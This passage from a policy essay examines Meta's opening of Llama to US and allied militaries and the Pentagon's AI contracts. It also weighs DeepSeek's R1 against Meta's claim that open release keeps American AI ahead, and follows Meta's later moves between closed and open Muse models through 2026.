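In September 2025, Meta extended the exception to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union (Joel Kaplan, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, 2025). Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the company would consider further countries "in consultation with the US government". That makes the exception look a little like an export license, although anyone can download Llama without one.

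Even with the extension, a French or German defense contractor would need Meta to waive another rule to build on Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The Llama 4 policy withholds rights to those models from companies based in the European Union.

The same month, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for the federal government, announced an arrangement with Meta that covers all federal departments, including civilian ones. Llama is free, so the arrangement involved no purchase. GSA checked that the models met federal requirements so that agencies would not each have to negotiate with Meta (GSA, 2025). This makes Llama easier to adopt but doesn't require any agency to use it.

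In a separate project, Meta and Anduril are developing wearable devices that use augmented and virtual reality to help soldiers perceive their surroundings and make decisions. Social Media Today described the devices as helmets. Kaplan called the program the largest effort of its kind, but presented it separately from Llama and did not say that the devices would run Llama. Anduril is on both of Meta's lists of Llama partners, but neither Clegg nor Kaplan said what it does with the models.

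### What the Pentagon uses

There is much less evidence of soldiers using Llama than of companies offering it to them. Tadross said in 2024 that some people in the combatant commands, which direct US military operations, could already use Defense Llama on certain networks, but he would not say which units or networks. The only military user Kaplan named in 2025 was the Army's Combined Arms Support Command, which was working with Meta on a pilot project to speed up routine repairs.

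The clearest case comes from the Army, where a small team at the Artificial Intelligence Integration Center runs a chatbot called CamoGPT. Aidan Doyle, a data engineer on the team, says in the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence* that they don't train language models but "simply host published, open-source models" from companies like Meta, Google and Mistral. This is the kind of local use that CSIS had in mind, though Meta is only one of several suppliers.

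Meta was not part of the Pentagon's largest recent AI agreements. In July 2025, the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI for national security missions (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). In May 2026, it cleared Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle to deploy AI on its classified networks (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The Pentagon's own AI platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

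The Pentagon is still interested in open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that they improve security. The Pentagon signed an agreement with Reflection, which TechSpot reported was working on open-source systems but had not yet released a model. It did not sign one with Meta, whose models had been available for years.

These lists do not prove that the military has stopped using Llama. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle were all Llama partners and could still supply it, and military units can download the weights without an agreement that would be announced publicly. Early in 2026, Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense* still advertised military models built on Llama 3, which was then almost two years old. That May, Scale won a $500 million Pentagon contract, five times the size of its previous one, to help sift data and support decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's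 *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026). Scale could do that work with other models, so the contract is not evidence that the military still uses Llama. Some units probably still run it, but Llama does not appear to be central to the Pentagon's plans.

In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model, under the Apache 2.0 license, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Apache 2.0 is a standard open source license with no list of forbidden uses, so both the Pentagon and the PLA can use the model without asking Meta for an exception.

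## DeepSeek and the claim that open release keeps American AI in the lead

When Meta opened Llama to the US military in November 2024, it also made the argument about China that it has relied on ever since. Clegg predicted that an open AI model would become the world's standard, and said the United States should want that model to be American. Less than three months later, DeepSeek, a Chinese startup backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released a model that anyone could download and that rivaled OpenAI's best reasoning model.

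### The American standard argument

Clegg's reasoning can be laid out in five steps:

1. Open models will become more capable, and more people will use them.
2. As this happens, a global open standard for AI is likely to emerge, as happened with Linux and Android, whether or not the United States takes part.
3. The standard will become embedded in infrastructure, manufacturing, finance and e-commerce around the world.
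4. China and other competitors are investing heavily in open models of their own.
5. The United States and other democracies should therefore want American open models to win.

The claim about Chinese investment described something already happening. The claims that open models would grow, that a single standard would emerge and that it would spread through the world economy were forecasts, and Clegg supported the idea of a standard only by comparison with Linux and Android. He also said little about what a country gains when foreigners build on a model it gives away. Zuckerberg later gave a partial answer in remarks quoted in Constellation Research's *Meta on DeepSeek, custom silicon, AI optimizing engineering and business*, saying that as more people used Llama, chipmakers and developer platforms would tune their products to it, making it cheaper to run.

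One weakness of the comparison is that language models are easier to replace than operating systems. Linux, a free operating system that runs much of the internet, and Android, Google's system for phones, keep their users because programs written for one operating system usually don't work on another. A language model takes in text and produces text, so a company can often replace one with another in an afternoon. Fine-tuned versions of a model and tools built around it do make switching harder, but these ties are much weaker.

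Android is also a poor example of an open standard that gives its home country power. Google's influence over Android phones comes largely from closed services such as its app store. When US sanctions cut off the Chinese company Huawei from those services in 2019, it could still use the open part of Android.

### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which makes it cheaper to train and run than its size suggests. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it beat every other open model, including Llama 3.1, and performed about as well as GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of tests, though it was weaker than both at recalling facts in English.

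R1, which followed in January 2025, is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1* how they trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, from V3's base model. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked whether math solutions were correct and whether code passed its tests. Training then made the answers that scored above the average for that question more likely. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American math competition for high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek also trained R1 on examples of readable reasoning, because R1-Zero tended to mix Chinese and English.

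The finished model roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in math and programming but knew fewer facts:

| Test | Subject | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition math, % correct | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests, percentile among human contestants | 96.3 | 96.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science, % correct | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA | Factual recall, % correct | 30.1 | 47.0 |

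DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. It acknowledged that its training data might have included reworded versions of older test questions. But R1 also did well on the 2025 AIME, which came out after it was trained, averaging 11.3 correct answers out of 15 to o1's 12.0. In late January, R1 tied for first with o1 and a Google model in one of the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

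DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT license, an open source license that allows almost any use. Unlike Llama's license, it has no list of forbidden uses and no limit on the size of the user's company. By the Open Source Initiative's standard for licenses, the Chinese model was more open than the American one.

DeepSeek's low costs attracted as much attention as its results. The company put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. Because it covers only chip time, it also excludes salaries and the price of buying the 2,048 chips. A later revision of the R1 paper put the additional cost of turning V3's base model into R1 at $294,000.

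These numbers describe the final training runs, so it is misleading to compare them with the $60 billion to $65 billion that Meta planned to invest in 2025, mostly in infrastructure for its whole business. A fairer comparison is with the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta trained on about eight times as many chips.

DeepSeek trained V3 from scratch, without using Llama's weights. It used the Transformer, the standard design for language models, which Google researchers published in 2017, and added its own methods to lower the model's cost. DeepSeek may also have learned from closed models. Guo and colleagues write that the web pages used to train V3 contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", though they say DeepSeek did not include them on purpose.

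DeepSeek used Llama's weights when it distilled R1 into six smaller models. It fine-tuned two Llama models and four Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model then solved 70.0 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 9.3 percent for GPT-4o. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent. The Llama version was better at science questions and the two were about equal at programming, so a Chinese base model less than half the size served DeepSeek roughly as well. The same examples worked on both families, which also shows how easily developers can switch between them.

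Despite the naming rule in Llama's license, DeepSeek called its versions DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama.

### Meta's reaction

*Meta is reportedly scrambling 'war rooms' of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), citing The Information, reported that Meta had set up four teams to study DeepSeek's new models. Two were to work out how DeepSeek had cut the cost of training and running its models, one was to find out what data it had used, and one was to consider redesigning Llama along the lines of DeepSeek's models. Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, had reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's latest model might outperform the next Llama. A Meta spokesperson said that the company regularly evaluated all competing models and looked forward to extending Llama's leadership among open models with Llama 4.

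On January 27, 2025, American and European technology stocks lost nearly $1 trillion in value, though investors thought the news about DeepSeek was good for Meta (Fortune, 2025). Two days later, on Meta's quarterly earnings call, Zuckerberg said DeepSeek had done several new things that Meta was "still digesting" and hoped to copy (Oreskovic, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg*). He did not think they were a reason to spend less on data centers. He repeated Clegg's argument for open release, saying that there would be a global open source standard and that "for our own national advantage it's important that it's an American standard." He said the news from China had "only strengthened our conviction."

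In his prepared remarks, Zuckerberg also said he thought 2025 could well be the year when Llama and open source became "the most advanced and widely used AI models" (Meta, *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call*, 2025). Meta had built Llama 3 to compete with closed models and wanted Llama 4 to lead.

### Two ways to read DeepSeek's success

Zuckerberg took DeepSeek as proof that open release works, and he had some grounds for this. A startup had published its weights and methods, and within days Meta, one of the world's richest companies, was studying them for ideas. DeepSeek also supports his argument in a July 2024 letter that closing American models would not hold China back. The company trained its own model, and the American help it got came mainly from published research and perhaps from the outputs of closed models. Keeping Llama's weights private would not have cut off either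 source.

But this evidence comes from one unusually capable company, so it does little to show whether closing models would slow weaker groups such as the makers of ChatBIT.

DeepSeek can also be seen as seriously weakening Meta's case, because it casts doubt on the premise that releasing American models keeps America in the lead. Meta had the advantages that Clegg expected to produce a "virtuous circle": it had started early, people had downloaded its models hundreds of millions of times, and thousands of outside developers were improving them. Yet DeepSeek overtook Llama's largest model five months after that model's release. Openness makes it hard to keep a lead, since competitors can read the same papers and download the same weights. If Clegg was right that the world would settle on one open standard, DeepSeek made it more likely that the standard would be Chinese.

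Meta's best reply is that if American companies stopped releasing weights, everyone who wanted an open model would have to use a Chinese one or something weaker. That is a good reason for America to compete in open models, but it's a more modest claim than Meta's original one, that open release keeps American AI in the lead. The argument also works only if American models are good enough for people to choose them, which a permissive license can't ensure.

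Zuckerberg's strengthened conviction is hard to count as evidence for either side. He said DeepSeek's success showed that openness worked, but if DeepSeek had failed, he could have cited Llama's lead as proof of the same thing. Better evidence would be whether American open models kept up afterwards and whether Meta continued to release them.

### From Llama 4 to Muse Spark Open

Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and did not take the lead. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes a "middling reaction" to the Llama family from users and in independent rankings. *Life After Llama* recounts critics' allegations that Llama 4's training data contained answers to benchmark questions. Meta denied training on test sets. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, whose co-founder Alexandr Wang became Meta's chief AI officer,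 and began hiring researchers on pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

The next month, in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would bring new safety concerns. The letter doesn't mention China or an American standard. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* contrasted it with his letter of a year earlier, which argued that open models would be safer and that releasing any one of them gave away little advantage. Safety may well have been the reason for the change. But Zuckerberg did not address whether holding back Meta's best models would put the United States at a disadvantage, as it would if the world really was about to choose a standard.

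In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. People could use it on Meta's website and in its app, but only selected partners could build on it. Fortune (2026) noted that this made it even more closed than the models Meta's rivals sold. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. Meanwhile, developers who had built products on Llama had no open successor from Meta, while Chinese companies kept publishing open models.

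Meta changed course again on August 10, 2026, when it released the small open model Muse Glimmer and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a much stronger model, within weeks. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) called them the largest American open source models. The same day, Meta published Zuckerberg's 6,500-word essay *The Future is for Everyone*. Its main argument is that everyone else will be worse off if a few companies or governments control superintelligence, so developers should spread it widely.

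China is a smaller part of Zuckerberg's essay, but several of his positions bear on it. He wrote that Americans would be richer and safer if the United States and its allies led their geopolitical rivals in AI, and he criticized American "restrictions" that he thought benefited "foreign labs", according to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026). eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* (2026) reports that he defended distillation on "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe". He also supported controls on chip exports to China, which he called "successful for slowing the progress of foreign labs", as quoted in The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision* (2026).

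The last two positions are in tension. A laboratory that is short of chips gains a great deal from training on a stronger model's answers, so protecting distillation partly offsets the chip controls. Zuckerberg could reply that officials can inspect chip shipments but can hardly police what people learn from a chatbot. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation. Meta has a commercial interest in protecting the practice, because it was trying to catch up with the companies whose models people were distilling.

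His support for chip controls raises a bigger problem for the case for open weights. In 2024 he had argued that keeping American models closed would not keep them from China. But if Chinese laboratories are slower because they lack chips, a strong model already trained on American chips would give them what they are missing, and Meta proposed to publish one. DeepSeek's work on Llama shows how a Chinese company can use such a release, though by 2026 Chinese companies also had strong open models of their own.

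In October 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open.

### Where open models stood in 2026

American companies still made the strongest models overall but kept them closed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. On its index of model capability, the gap was similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Such estimates depend heavily on the choice of tests. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see, so open models may be further behind than their public scores suggest. It also found that the gap had been smallest around the release of R1, so DeepSeek's near-tie with OpenAI did not last.

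Clegg's argument, however, depends more on which models people use than on a lead of a few months. Anyone who wants to change a model and run it on their own computers needs the weights, so America's lead in closed models does little to make American models the open standard.
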